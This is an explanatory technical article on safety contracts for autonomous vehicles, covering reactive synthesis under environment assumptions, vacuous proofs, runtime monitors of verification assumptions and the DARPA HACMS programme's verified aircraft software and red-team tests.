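> longest delay ≤ (T₁ + R₁) + (T₂ + R₂) + … + (Tₙ + Rₙ)

In the original brake assistant, the last three components ran every 50 ms. With the deadlines above as values of Rᵢ, they could together take up to 205 ms, including 150 ms of waiting. Like the braking sum, this bound is usually pessimistic. It also depends on worst-case run times, which LAAS's *Multi-core architectures and mission-critical systems* calls pessimistic by definition. These times are harder to establish when several processor cores share memory.

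Perception software may have no worst-case run time unless the engineer limits the number of objects it processes per frame. That limit then becomes an assumption about how many objects are on the street, and the software must choose which to ignore when there are more. Many teams rely on measurement instead. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how developers at the Technical University of Munich continuously monitor run times and end-to-end delays in their ROS 2 software and tune it with a mathematical model of latency. Such monitoring finds bottlenecks, but delays longer than any it has recorded could still occur.

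## What if the assumptions are false, or can never be true?

A contract claims only "if A then G", which is true whenever A is false. So a proof that assumes a delay of at most 0.5 s stays valid when the software takes 0.6 s, but it does not apply to that run.

If A can never be true, a verifier will accept "if A then G" for any G, so the proof is vacuous. A team could have such a proof for a car that hits every obstacle. If A can be true but fails during a run, the contract doesn't limit what the component does afterwards. This matters most when a program builds the planner, because the program may use any behaviour that the formula allows.

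### Building a planner from its specification

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a system from its specification. The engineer writes environment assumptions A and system goals G in temporal logic, and a program searches for a planner that makes "A implies G" true whatever the environment does. The program treats the search as a game in which, at each step, the environment makes a move, such as another driver pulling out, and the planner responds. A planner that wins against every possible sequence of moves is correct by construction. If no such planner exists, the specification is unrealisable.

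For full linear temporal logic, the computation can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. A cost of 2^(2^n) steps is about 4 billion at n = 5 and about 18 billion billion at n = 6. Nir Piterman and colleagues therefore introduced a restricted form called GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1. A GR(1) specification contains starting conditions, rules that apply at every step, and conditions that must recur forever. Its core is:

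> if a₁, …, aₘ each hold again and again, then g₁, …, gₙ each hold again and again

According to *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019), the time to solve a GR(1) game grows with the square of the number of states. Each extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of states and so quadruple the time.

The algorithm starts from the states where a goal holds and works backwards, adding every state from which the planner can force the system closer to them. It also adds states where the planner can wait while one of the assumed conditions stays false, because a run that waits there forever makes A false and so satisfies the formula.

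### A planner that blocks the lane itself

Suppose a car must drive through a single free lane between parked vehicles to reach its exit. A van coming the other way is in the lane. The car can wait in a bay at the side of the road or at the mouth of the lane, and the van can leave only if the mouth is free. The specification is:

> A: whenever the lane is blocked, it eventually clears
> G: the car eventually reaches its exit

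Without A, no planner can win, because the van might stay in the lane forever. With A, a planner that waits in the bay wins, because the van leaves and the car drives through. But a planner that waits at the mouth also wins. It blocks the van, so the lane never clears and A is false. That makes "A implies G" true, although the car never reaches its exit. The synthesis program may return either planner. If it is also set to favor planners that wait closer to the exit, it will return the one that blocks the van.

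Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win as long as no player gets hurt, and then injures a player. They also explain that GR(1) tools use a stricter kind of implication, in which the system must obey its step-by-step rules for at least as long as the environment obeys its own. The car therefore can't ram the van to keep it in the lane. But it can still wait at the mouth of the lane, because waiting breaks none of those rules and the assumption that fails is an "eventually", which can't be violated at any single moment.

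The engineer can repair the assumption:

> A′: whenever the lane is blocked, either it eventually clears or the car is later at the mouth

If the car stays at the mouth, A′ is now true and the car still misses its exit, so the formula is false and the planner has to use the bay. The environment can satisfy A′ whatever the car does. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) requires this of every assumption, and *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) makes it part of the definition of an environment assumption. An engineer can test the condition by swapping the players and checking whether the environment can win with the assumption as its goal. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* imposes a similar requirement on the assumptions it generates for designs with several modules, where one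 module's assumption becomes another's guarantee.

### Where the assumptions come from

Engineers often find out that they need an assumption only when the program reports that the specification is unrealisable. Chatterjee and colleagues compute one from the specification alone, in two steps:

1. They find the environment moves that lead from a state where the two players could still meet the specification by cooperating to one where they couldn't, and forbid those moves. There is a unique smallest set of moves to forbid, and the program finds it in polynomial time.
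2. They add fairness conditions, which require the environment to make certain moves again and again if the run keeps returning to the states where those moves are available. Finding the smallest set of such moves is NP-hard, so the program settles for a set from which it can't remove any single move.

They prove that the resulting assumption makes the specification realisable and that the environment can satisfy it. But they show that there may be no single weakest assumption. Suppose the car must commit to one of two blocked lanes and can't turn back. "The left lane eventually clears" is enough, because the car can choose that lane, and so is "the right lane eventually clears". "One of the two eventually clears" is weaker than both, but it isn't enough because the car doesn't know which lane to choose. An existing component does have a unique weakest assumption, because its behaviour is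 already fixed.

A different approach starts from the environment's winning plan, called a counter-strategy. In the narrow street, the counter-strategy is that the van never moves. In the method of Wenchao Li, Lili Dworkin and Seshia, engineers write templates with blanks for signal names. A program fills in the blanks, looks for a statement that is true of the counter-strategy, and adds its opposite as an assumption. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, 2013) removes the need for templates by extracting patterns directly from the counter-strategy's states. For the van, the pattern is "from some point on, the lane is always blocked", and its opposite is "again and again, the lane is clear". This is equivalent to assumption A, which the car can make false by waiting at the mouth.

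Alur and colleagues discard any candidate that contradicts the existing assumptions, since a contradiction would make every specification trivially realisable. This check requires only that some trace satisfy the assumptions, and assumption A passes it. Their search is sound, but it can fail to find a solution within the depth the user sets. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) notes that this kind of step-by-step search can also return more assumptions than necessary, because it never checks whether a subset would be enough.

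An assumption can make synthesis succeed and still be wrong about the world. In one of Alur and colleagues' examples, a system must grant requests, and the environment can send a "clear" signal that blocks the grants. Two of the three solutions they list forbid the environment from ever sending "clear". Chatterjee and colleagues give a similar example from hardware design and note that a system built on such an assumption would ignore the signal. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) warns that engineers may choose assumptions to make a specification realisable rather than to describe the environment. "Every blocked lane eventually clears" is an assumption of this kind, since a broken-down van may stay until someone tows it.

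### Planners that leave the environment a way out

Majumdar and colleagues keep the assumptions and change the winning condition. Their planner must be non-conflicting, which means that at every point in a run, the environment must still have some way to satisfy its recurring assumptions. In the street example, a car that stays at the mouth fails this condition because it leaves the van no way out.

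The condition can't be written as an extra assumption or guarantee, because whether a run is acceptable depends on what the environment could have done instead, and a single trace doesn't record that. Like non-interference, it can't be expressed as a set of acceptable traces. The algorithm therefore enforces it directly, counting a waiting state as winning only if the environment has a move that leads toward the end of the wait.

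The method was tested on a maze where two robots must each keep visiting their own corners and share a passage one cell wide. The standard algorithm, as implemented in the tool slugs, always returned a strategy for one robot that blocked the other.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard: states in strategy | Standard: time | Non-conflicting: states in strategy | Non-conflicting: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
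| 3 × 2 | 10 | under 1 s | 46 | under 1 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 | 21 s | 5,799 | 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 | under 1 s | 14,259 | 32 s |

The worst-case running time of the two algorithms grows at the same rate, but the non-conflicting one was about ten times slower in the 3 × 20 maze. The blocking strategies have few states because parking in the other robot's way takes little planning. When the other robot could jump over the first one, which made blocking impossible, the standard strategy for the smallest maze grew from 10 states to 35.

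The guarantee also assumes that the environment can use whatever way out remains. In the maze, the other robot may need to return to its starting corner to recharge before going on, but the strategy leaves it only the direct route. In the street, the van might have to reverse before it can pull out, so a planner that left space only in front would still trap it.

### Planners that tolerate broken assumptions

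A non-conflicting planner doesn't cause its assumptions to be violated, but other drivers can still violate them. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system that works correctly if fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When too many arrive, a synthesised controller may stop serving planes altogether, because the violated assumption already makes the formula true. A sensible controller would ignore the extra planes or respond a little more slowly.

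*Resilience to intermittent assumption violations in reactive synthesis* (Ehlers and Topcu, 2014) shows how to build planners that still meet their guarantees after a limited number of assumption violations. According to Bloem and colleagues, a k-resilient planner tolerates up to k violations of the step-by-step assumptions between violation-free periods that are long enough for it to recover. Suppose the planner in the narrow street assumes that no vehicle enters the lane while the car is in it. If one driver does, a 1-resilient planner must still get the car to its exit, for example by reversing to the bay and trying again. Tolerating more violations of one assumption can mean tolerating fewer of another, so the method gives the engineer all the best trade-offs. The planner guarantees nothing if more than k violations occur without a recovery period between them.

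*Correct High-level Robot Behavior in Environments with Unexpected Events* (Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit, 2014) adds recovery steps that let a robot continue toward its goals after an assumption is violated, whenever possible. Unlike a k-resilient planner, this method doesn't choose the robot's normal behaviour to make recovery easier.

*Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) describes a method that lets the system break some guarantees, but ensures that finitely many violations of the safety assumptions cause only finitely many violations of the safety guarantees. This suits a system that can recover from a missed request, but not a car, for which a single collision is unacceptable. *Synthesizing robust systems* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) describes a stricter method, in which the system must recover from temporary violations with as few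 errors as possible, and must keep as many guarantees as possible if an "eventually" assumption fails. An engineer using either method for driving would have to exclude collision avoidance from the guarantees that the planner may break.

Another option is to rewrite the specification after a violation. Georgescu and colleagues give the example of a controller that shares a data bus between two devices. It must eventually grant every request, but never while the bus is locked. The specification assumes that the bus is never locked. When the bus did lock, an earlier repair method deleted this assumption and the rule against granting access to a locked bus. Georgescu and colleagues instead weaken the assumption to "the bus is unlocked again and again", which keeps all the original guarantees. They report the same result in all five case studies. The repair works in this example because the devices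 can wait. If a guarantee has a deadline, such as braking within 0.5 s, it is not enough to assume that the brakes will eventually work again.

### Assumptions that no run satisfies

An engineer who verifies an existing planner is tempted to assume too much, because a stronger assumption never makes the planner's proof harder. If the assumption is strong enough, the proof becomes vacuous.

This can happen when two reasonable assumptions contradict each other. Suppose a proof of the braking example assumes that the distance estimate is within 3 m of the truth and, because a filter smooths it, changes by at most 1 m per frame. At 20 m/s the true distance falls by 2 m per frame, so the estimate falls behind by at least 1 m per frame. If the first frame arrives 60 m from the obstacle, the estimate is at least 57 m. Seven frames later the car is 46 m away and the estimate is at least 50 m, an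 error of at least 4 m. Until then the estimate is above 50 m, so the planner hasn't braked. No run in which the car gets this close satisfies both assumptions, so a verifier would accept the claim that the car always stops in time, even for a planner that never brakes. The contradiction may not show up in the composed contract, for the same reason as in the wet-road and dry-road example.

An assumption can also conflict with another component's guarantee. Suppose the perception contract assumes a speed below 15 m/s at night, while the speed controller guarantees at least 18 m/s on a clear motorway. Each contract is fine alone, but the perception contract guarantees nothing on a clear motorway at night. An engineer who tries to discharge the speed assumption will find the conflict, because the basic rule's second premise fails. The team will miss it if they record the 15 m/s limit as a condition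 of use without comparing it with the controller's contract.

Some assumptions are consistent but false in practice. A solver can easily find a trace that satisfies "the network detects every pedestrian", but the lidar detector tested on nuScenes missed more than a third of labelled pedestrians. A proof based on this assumption would therefore cover few drives through a busy street. The safety proof for the landing aircraft had a similar problem because the estimates often fell outside the learned contract.

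### How to detect a vacuous proof

Ilan Beer and colleagues, and then Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi, developed vacuity detection for model checkers in the late 1990s. The earlier requirement, that whenever the traffic light is red the car stops within three seconds, holds in any model where the light is never red. To detect this, the model checker replaces "the car stops within three seconds" with "false" and runs again. If the new formula also passes, the light is never red and the original passed vacuously. If it fails, the checker returns a trace on which the light turns red and the car stops. The engineer can examine this trace, called an interesting witness, to see whether the requirement works as intended.

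More generally, a part of a formula has no effect if the formula stays true whatever replaces that part. If the part occurs only once, this can be checked with one extra run of the model checker, replacing the part with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy. In a contract, replacing G with "false" tests whether any trace satisfies A, and replacing A with "true" tests whether the component satisfies G without the assumption. For synthesis, *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes how to find superfluous assumptions and the positions from which the system can falsify its safety assumptions.

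The engineer should test the assembled system as well as the assumptions alone. In the narrow street, A passes alone because the van can leave while the car is in the bay. If the planner always waits at the mouth, no trace of the assembled system satisfies A, so the test exposes the problem. But a planner that waits in the bay for a minute and then moves to the mouth would pass, because the van might leave during that minute. To catch this, the engineer has to check Majumdar and colleagues' condition that the van still has a way out from every state the system can reach.

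Three checks cover most of these problems:

1. Find a trace of the assembled system on which every assumption holds, and look at it. In the braking example, the engineer can ask a solver for a run in which the car gets within 46 m of the obstacle. With the smoothing assumption, there is none.
2. Try to prove something false. Negate the guarantee, or remove the brake command from the planner, and confirm that the proof fails. If the verifier can prove both a guarantee and its opposite, no trace satisfies the assumptions.
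3. Measure on recorded drives how often each assumption holds over a whole run. Only this check can catch an assumption that is consistent but false on the road, and for distance estimates it needs recordings that include the true distance. No finite recording can disprove "every blocked lane eventually clears", so the engineer has to add a deadline, such as five minutes. The recordings then show how often lanes stay blocked for longer, and the planner needs another route for those cases.

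## Can assumptions be checked while the system runs?

Recorded drives show how often an assumption has held in the past, and the offline test by Peper and colleagues can show that a new environment differs from the old one. To find out whether an assumption holds on the present drive, the car needs a run-time monitor. What a monitor can check depends on what the car's sensors measure. The assumptions in the braking example differ in this respect:

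| Assumption | How the car could check it | What the check relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The car travels at 20 m/s or less | Wheel-speed sensors | The sensors work |
| A frame arrives every 0.1 s | The computer's clock | The clock works |
| The obstacle is stationary | Radar, which measures relative speed | The radar detects the obstacle |
| The brakes can deliver 6 m/s² | A motion sensor, but only during hard braking | The road ahead has the same grip |
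| The distance estimate is within 3 m of the truth | Comparison with another sensor | The other sensor is accurate |

The assumptions in the first two rows are easy to check. For example, a safety proof by Yang, cited by Li and colleagues, assumes that at most k measurements are missing in any window of m. A monitor only has to count the missing measurements. However, engineers can't monitor an assumption that nobody wrote down, and sensing and perception accounted for only 8.5% of the assumption labels in Li and colleagues' survey, compared with 53.8% for modelling.

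### Why the distance estimate is different

A monitor can only compare the camera's distance estimate with something other than the true distance, because the car wouldn't need the estimate if it could measure the true distance directly.

One option is to compare each distance estimate with the previous one. At 20 m/s the true distance falls by 2 m per frame. With errors of up to 3 m either way, the estimate may fall by as much as 8 m or rise by as much as 4 m without breaking the contract. A monitor can flag any change outside this range, but it would miss the network described earlier that always overestimates by 7 m.

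Another option is to compare the camera with a second sensor, such as a radar whose reading is always within 1 m of the truth. If the camera's permitted error is 3 m, the two sensors can differ by up to 4 m, so a monitor that never raises a false alarm must accept differences up to 4 m. But the sensors can also differ by 4 m when the camera's error is 5 m, which is too large for the braking proof. The proof holds for errors up to about 4.6 m, so the alarm limit can be at most about 3.6 m. With that limit, some estimates with permitted errors between 2.6 and 3 m will trigger false alarms.

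All of this depends on the radar being accurate to within 1 m. The monitor replaces an assumption about a neural network with one about a simpler sensor, which is easier to test. It still fails if both sensors miss the same obstacle, because it then has nothing to compare.

### Monitors derived from a proof

An engineer who writes a monitor by hand may check the wrong condition. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) avoids this by deriving the monitor from the model used in the safety proof, which combines the controller's rules with equations for the physics. A theorem prover turns this model into a formula about two successive sets of readings, which is true only if the model could have produced the second set from the first. As long as the formula holds at every step, the safety proof applies to the current run.

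Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, put such monitors on a small robot that drives toward an obstacle. The robot is d away from the obstacle, its top speed is V, and its controller runs at least once every ε seconds. The monitor accepts a new speed v if:

> v = 0, or (d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v ≤ V)

The robot may move only if it couldn't reach the obstacle before the next decision, even at top speed. With a top speed V of 25 cm/s and at most ε = 0.22 s between decisions, it must stop at the first reading below 5.5 cm. The controller can be any unverified program, because a verified fallback takes over when the monitor rejects a command. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares this arrangement to an older design called Simplex. Bohrer and colleagues tested a faulty controller that sped up near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the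 obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it.

A second monitor checks the physical world, for example whether the distance has shrunk faster than the robot's top speed allows. If an obstacle moves toward the robot, this monitor raises an alarm and the fallback stops the robot, but the proof no longer guarantees that stopping is enough. Mitsch and Platzer explain that a guarantee between readings needs a limit on how far reality may deviate from the model. With such a limit, they derive a third monitor that checks before each action whether the system would stay safe until the next decision, even under the worst deviation allowed.

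These monitors take little computation to derive and run. For a model of adaptive cruise control, the prover took 3.3 seconds to produce a controller monitor with 78 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators.

Bohrer and colleagues' proof assumes the sensor readings are true. Their laser sensor was off by up to 3 cm, which they covered with a safety margin, and it detected obstacles only about 94% of the time. Neither monitor would detect an obstacle that the laser never registered. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state, but any limit on sensor error is still an assumption.

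### Choosing assumptions that the car can check

Seshia and colleagues suggest "introspective environment modelling", in which engineers look for assumptions that are sufficient for safety and that the car can check efficiently while driving, ideally the weakest such assumptions. In the braking example, "the camera is within 3 m of the truth" would become "the camera and the radar differ by at most 3.6 m", together with the conditions in which the radar meets its specification. The TaxiNet monitor follows the same principle, since Păsăreanu and colleagues derived an assumption that mentions only the network's estimates.

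A program can also learn when a network is reliable. A team drives the car in a simulator that records the true distance, then labels each moment by whether the network's estimate was within 3 m of it. The team then trains a classifier to predict the label from quantities the car can measure, such as brightness, speed and the wiper setting. Li, Yang and colleagues did something similar in their aircraft landing study, where they identified the light levels and sun angles in which their contract was usable. An aircraft could check the light with a sensor and work out the sun's angle from its position and the time. Like that contract, a learned monitor covers only the conditions that the team varied, so a monitor trained with clean lenses may approve estimates made through a dirty lens.

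### Combining several uncertain monitors

Some monitors can give only a probability that an assumption holds. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) combine such probabilities in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*. They first prove the system safe under explicit assumptions. They then build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it, so that an assumption given 80% confidence holds about 80% of the time. Finally, they combine the monitors' confidences. If the proof needs two assumptions, the simplest method is to multiply, so confidences of 90% and 80% give 72%.

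They tested this on a simulated underwater vehicle that must stay 10 to 50 m from a pipeline. One monitor estimated whether the vehicle's position and heading were in the region where the proof had succeeded. The other checked whether its recent movement fitted the model, which it might not if a fin was stuck. The researchers then measured how often a moment from which the vehicle stayed safe received higher confidence than one from which it didn't. Guessing would score 50%. The first monitor scored 80%, the second 66%, and the product of their confidences 82%. On a simulated car that had to climb a hill, the monitors scored 70% and 67%, and the product 78%.

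The team also adjusted the calibration to penalise overconfidence. For the underwater vehicle, the product had overstated safety by as much as 18 percentage points at some confidence levels, and after the adjustment it no longer did so at any level. But unnecessary caution increased, and the average gap between stated confidence and the actual rate of safe outcomes grew from 11 to 31 points. The adjustment barely helped with the hill-climbing car, where predictions above 90% remained overconfident. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore suggest using the combined confidence as an early warning, not as the final basis for deciding whether the system is safe.

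Multiplying also treats the assumptions as failing independently. If a single cause can break both, the product understates the chance that both hold, which is a safe error. But when the proof needs only one of two redundant sensors, as with the redundant channels discussed earlier, treating their failures as independent is dangerous because it understates the chance that both fail.

### Which component broke its contract?

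A simulator records the true positions of all objects, so a monitor there can check a perception contract directly. In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta used this to trace crashes to components. They ran the driving agent InterFuser in the CARLA simulator on a three-lane highway with two other cars, in 144 scenarios and two kinds of weather.

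The perception contract required the agent to place the other cars in the correct lane and within 2 m of their true positions. The control contract required it to brake when the estimated gap to the car ahead was at most the braking distance plus 1 m. OCRA, one of the contract tools described earlier, proved that these contracts, together with some assumptions about the surroundings, rule out a collision.

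The first attempt at this proof failed because the gap could change from safe to unsafe in a single step of the model, before the car was required to brake. The researchers then assumed that this doesn't happen. The assumption was false in 146 of the 288 simulator runs, which they attribute to other cars cutting in dangerously.

The car crashed in 62 runs. For each crash, the researchers examined the period from the moment the gap became dangerous:

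| Contract broken before the crash | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Both perception and control | 51 |
| Perception only | 7 |
| Control only | 1 |
| Neither | 3 |

In the last three, another car hit the agent's car from behind and dragged it along, and the crash detector counted this as a frontal collision. The monitors traced only eight crashes to a single component. Splitting the control component into a planner and a braking decision showed that in 44 crashes the agent failed to brake although its own calculation indicated danger, which gives developers a specific fault to fix.

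None of the assumptions about the surroundings failed in the period before a crash, and Goyal and colleagues conclude that these assumptions were correct. But the assumptions apply only while the gap is longer than the braking distance. The gap was that long at some point before only one of the crashes, so in the other cases the assumptions could not have failed.

That crash is also the only one the researchers call avoidable. Their test is strict, because a car following a moving vehicle can often avoid a collision with less than its full stopping distance. Even so, an alarm raised when the gap became dangerous would often have come late. InterFuser detected nothing beyond 20 m, and a car braking at the 4.6 m/s² the study assumes can stop within that distance only from 49 km/h or less.

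The perception contract failed in 169 runs, and at least 110 of these ended without a crash. The failures are useful warnings to developers about faults that could cause a crash in other traffic. But a monitor that braked a car on the road after every such failure would often brake when no collision was coming.

### Where does the operational design domain end?

Developers write down assumptions about the whole vehicle as its operational design domain (ODD). ISO 34503, a 2023 standard, provides a common vocabulary for ODDs. It sorts conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light), and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). A developer might specify motorways, speeds up to 20 m/s, no snow, and rain below a certain intensity.

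A condition can be precise but hard for the car to check. Weather services measure rain in millimetres per hour, while a car's rain sensor reacts to drops on the windscreen. The condition can also be the wrong one. The braking proof needs a condition on grip rather than rainfall, because a road stays wet after the rain stops. A rainfall monitor would then report that the car was inside its ODD while the brakes could deliver only 5 m/s².

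Other boundaries are clear but hard to detect in time. Suppose the braking car, travelling at 20 m/s, enters fog in which its camera can detect obstacles only 30 m away. With the same estimation error, frame interval and brakes as before, it can stop within 30 m from at most about 15 m/s. Slowing to that speed at a gentle 2 m/s² takes about 45 m. A monitor that measures visibility at the car's position raises the alarm only after the car has entered the fog, when it should already have slowed down.

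Regulators are also concerned about late detection of poor visibility. In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system, after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to assess whether the system could detect such conditions and respond appropriately.

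### False alarms and the time left to respond

Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose the camera breaks its 3 m bound on one frame in 10,000. The monitor catches 99% of these violations and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other frames. At ten frames a second, that is about 3.6 violations and 36 false alarms an hour, so about ten out of eleven alarms are false. Braking hard on a false alarm is dangerous because the car behind may not stop in time.

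Requiring two alarms in a row would cut the false alarms to about one every 28 hours, if they occurred independently. But waiting for the second alarm adds a frame of delay, which is more than the braking example allows.

The time available depends on when the assumption fails. If the camera starts to overestimate distance when the obstacle is 60 m away, the car has about 0.8 s before it reaches 43.3 m, the last point at which full braking still prevents a collision. If the error begins at the frame that should have triggered braking, the car has less than 0.1 s. The team can gain time by making the planner brake at an estimated 54 m instead of 50 m. This adds 0.2 s, enough for two more frames, but the car then brakes earlier for every obstacle.

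*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying, for each monitored condition, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event. It also recommends watching for gradual changes, such as rising uncertainty or more frequent interventions by a safety filter, which can reveal a shrinking margin before any threshold is crossed. Monitors can also fail, for example because their data are stale or they produce more alerts than anyone can handle. The paper therefore recommends specifying what happens when a monitor fails and keeping critical protection on the machine itself in case a remote service goes down.

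## Has the method worked on real vehicles?

Most of the evidence so far comes from models, simulators and small robots. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has tried to go further in two programmes. High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) began in 2012 and aimed to build vehicle software without the flaws attackers exploit, such as code that writes past the end of its memory. Assured Autonomy dealt with vehicles with learned components.

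HACMS was about security, so the environment in its contracts included an attacker. The researchers assumed that attackers knew the whole design, including the source code, but could not physically reach the vehicle. They also assumed that the hardware was correct (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*).

### Two aircraft and a team of attackers

Researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter, and Boeing engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter about 10 m long that can fly itself but carries a safety pilot during tests. On each aircraft, a mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs the camera, while a flight computer reads the sensors and moves the controls. A separate team worked on ground vehicles. According to the *SMACCM* project page from Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the operating system that HACMS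 used, that team built tools for engineers who are not experts in verification.

The programme began with an attack on the unmodified vehicles. DARPA hired professional security testers, called the Red Team, and gave them the documentation and source code for six weeks. They took control of the quadcopter in flight. They also compromised the helicopter within an hour (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018, *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*).

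### How the proof was divided

Cofer and colleagues argue that the rebuilt aircraft's design has the required properties, that each component meets its contract, that the operating system keeps the components apart, and that the installed software matches the design.

The operating system matters because the proof rules described earlier assume that components affect each other only through their declared inputs and outputs. On an ordinary computer, a faulty program may overwrite another program's memory, and then neither contract can be relied on. The mission computers therefore ran seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that has full control of the processor) whose developers proved that its code meets its specification. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a further proof that a component can change only the data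 that the system's access policy lets it change. If component 1 may only send messages to component 2, the only things it can change outside itself are component 2's message buffer and the state of the thread that receives the message.

The researchers created a programming language called Ivory for the components. Its rules exclude common memory errors but don't guarantee that a program does the right thing. A tool called Trusted Build then used the design model to generate the code that connects the components.

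AGREE proved properties of the design from the component contracts. One set concerned the messages that ground stations send to the helicopter under a NATO protocol. The protocol gives each station a level of control. A station at level 3 may operate the camera, while steering the aircraft requires level 4 or 5. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the final report on the aircraft work, describes contracts that the engineers wrote from the protocol's text and from discussions with Boeing. Two of them fit together as in the basic rule:

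- Authentication: any request for control that the component passes on has its fields, such as the requested level, within their valid ranges.
- Level manager: if those fields are valid, the component forwards a command only when the current level permits it.

The first guarantee discharges the second component's assumption. AGREE then proved that a navigation command reaches the next component only while the current level is at least 4, and that a request for control arriving at level 3 takes effect within 200 ms.

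AGREE assumes that the lowest-level contracts hold. Cofer and colleagues note that someone must verify them by other means, such as model checking or testing. Ivory alone could not verify the level manager's contract, because a program can be free of memory errors and still forward a command at the wrong level.

### What the design proofs left out

The helicopter model covered five components. Two of their contracts were empty, and a third didn't describe the flight modes fully, so AGREE could prove only two of the four intended properties about them.

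The engineers also had to simplify the model by assuming that components never interrupt each other, which was false. Rockwell Collins argues that this does little harm, and the model's timing figures support this. Each of the five components runs for at most 50 microseconds, so interruptions by the other four would add about 0.2 ms to a run, compared with a limit of 200 ms.

A second false assumption is harder to dismiss. In the model, a new message overwrites the previous one, while the real software puts messages in a queue. This simplification made AGREE wrongly report that the helicopter could lose an uploaded route. The simplification could also hide a real delay, because a queued message may have to wait behind others. The engineers also assumed, without proof, that the software converts messages correctly when it passes them between components.

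A more useful counterexample involved the helicopter's manual waypoint mode, which the engineers expected it could enter only while a station held level 4 or 5. AGREE found a run in which a station at level 4 sends the command and then gives up control before the software has finished changing mode, so the helicopter enters the mode with no station in control. Rockwell Collins suggests that the property was badly worded, because it should refer to the station's level when it sent the command.

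On the quadcopter, the researchers proved that the software drops every unauthenticated message and that the motor controller eventually acts on every properly authenticated message that reaches the aircraft. The second is a liveness property without a deadline, so a command that took effect an hour after it arrived would satisfy it.

### What the attackers could still do

The Red Team got six more weeks with the first rebuilt quadcopter, again with the source code, and could not break into it remotely. In the next phase, they also got administrator access to a part of the mission computer that ran Linux and the camera software. On the quadcopter, they destroyed the camera program in flight, but everything needed for flight kept working.

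Boeing repeated the exercise on the helicopter in February 2017, with two simulated attacks from on board:

| Attack | Original software | Rebuilt software |
|---|---|---|
| A compromised USB device sends commands to disable the camera | The camera stops working | The attack stays inside the data logger |
| Altered camera software steers the helicopter toward a forbidden area | No protection | A monitor makes the helicopter hold its position inside the boundary |

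Cofer and colleagues report that the testers found no exploitable vulnerability in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. The Red Team's final report described the vehicles as resilient against "most forms of attack".

The result is some evidence for the new design, because attacks in the same kind of test had succeeded against the original aircraft. But the engineers had also added authentication and rewritten much of the software, and no test compared the new design with and without its proofs. The test with administrator access is better evidence for separation, because the attackers started inside the computer and only the kernel's boundaries could stop them.

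Some public claims went further than this evidence. At a briefing covered in Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins said the team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker". Klein and colleagues, however, write that their tools "do not yet provide an overall proof of system security".

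### How much code the proofs covered

A full correctness proof takes a lot of work. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of C, and its proof has about 480,000 lines. According to Fisher and colleagues, writing the kernel took two person-years and proving it correct took 11, not counting nine spent improving the proof tools. The helicopter's mission computer originally had about 87,000 lines of code, and its flight computer had about 40,000 after Boeing moved it to a new operating system. At 11 person-years per 10,000 lines, proving all of this code correct would take about 140 person-years.

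HACMS avoided this cost by proving the kernel and using weaker evidence elsewhere. The quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of "high-assurance" code after the first phase, but this doesn't mean that anyone had proved each line correct. On the final helicopter, the evidence varied by component:

| Software | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mission computer's kernel | Proof that the code meets its specification |
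| Message handling and waypoint control | Ivory's protection against memory errors |
| Camera control and data logger | None, but the kernel isolates them |
| Innermost control loop | None beyond Boeing's earlier development work, since the original code remained |
| Flight computer's operating system | None from the programme, since it was an unverified commercial product |

Cofer and colleagues accepted an unverified operating system on the flight computer because only the mission computer has contact with the outside world. This protects the operating system from attackers, but it could still have faults that occur without an attack.

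Even in the first row, the proofs apparently did not fully cover the kernel version that flew. The helicopter's mission computer used an Intel Core i7, which isn't on Klein and colleagues' list of processors with machine-checked proofs. They list the full set only for ARMv7, a family of ARM processors. For the ARM processors that support Linux partitions in hardware, they list only the proof that the kernel's code meets its specification.

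The researchers had not finished a formal proof that Ivory's compiler always produces memory-safe code. The compiler inserted about 2,500 checks into the quadcopter's software for errors such as overflow and division by zero, and the researchers still hoped to prove that these checks never fail.

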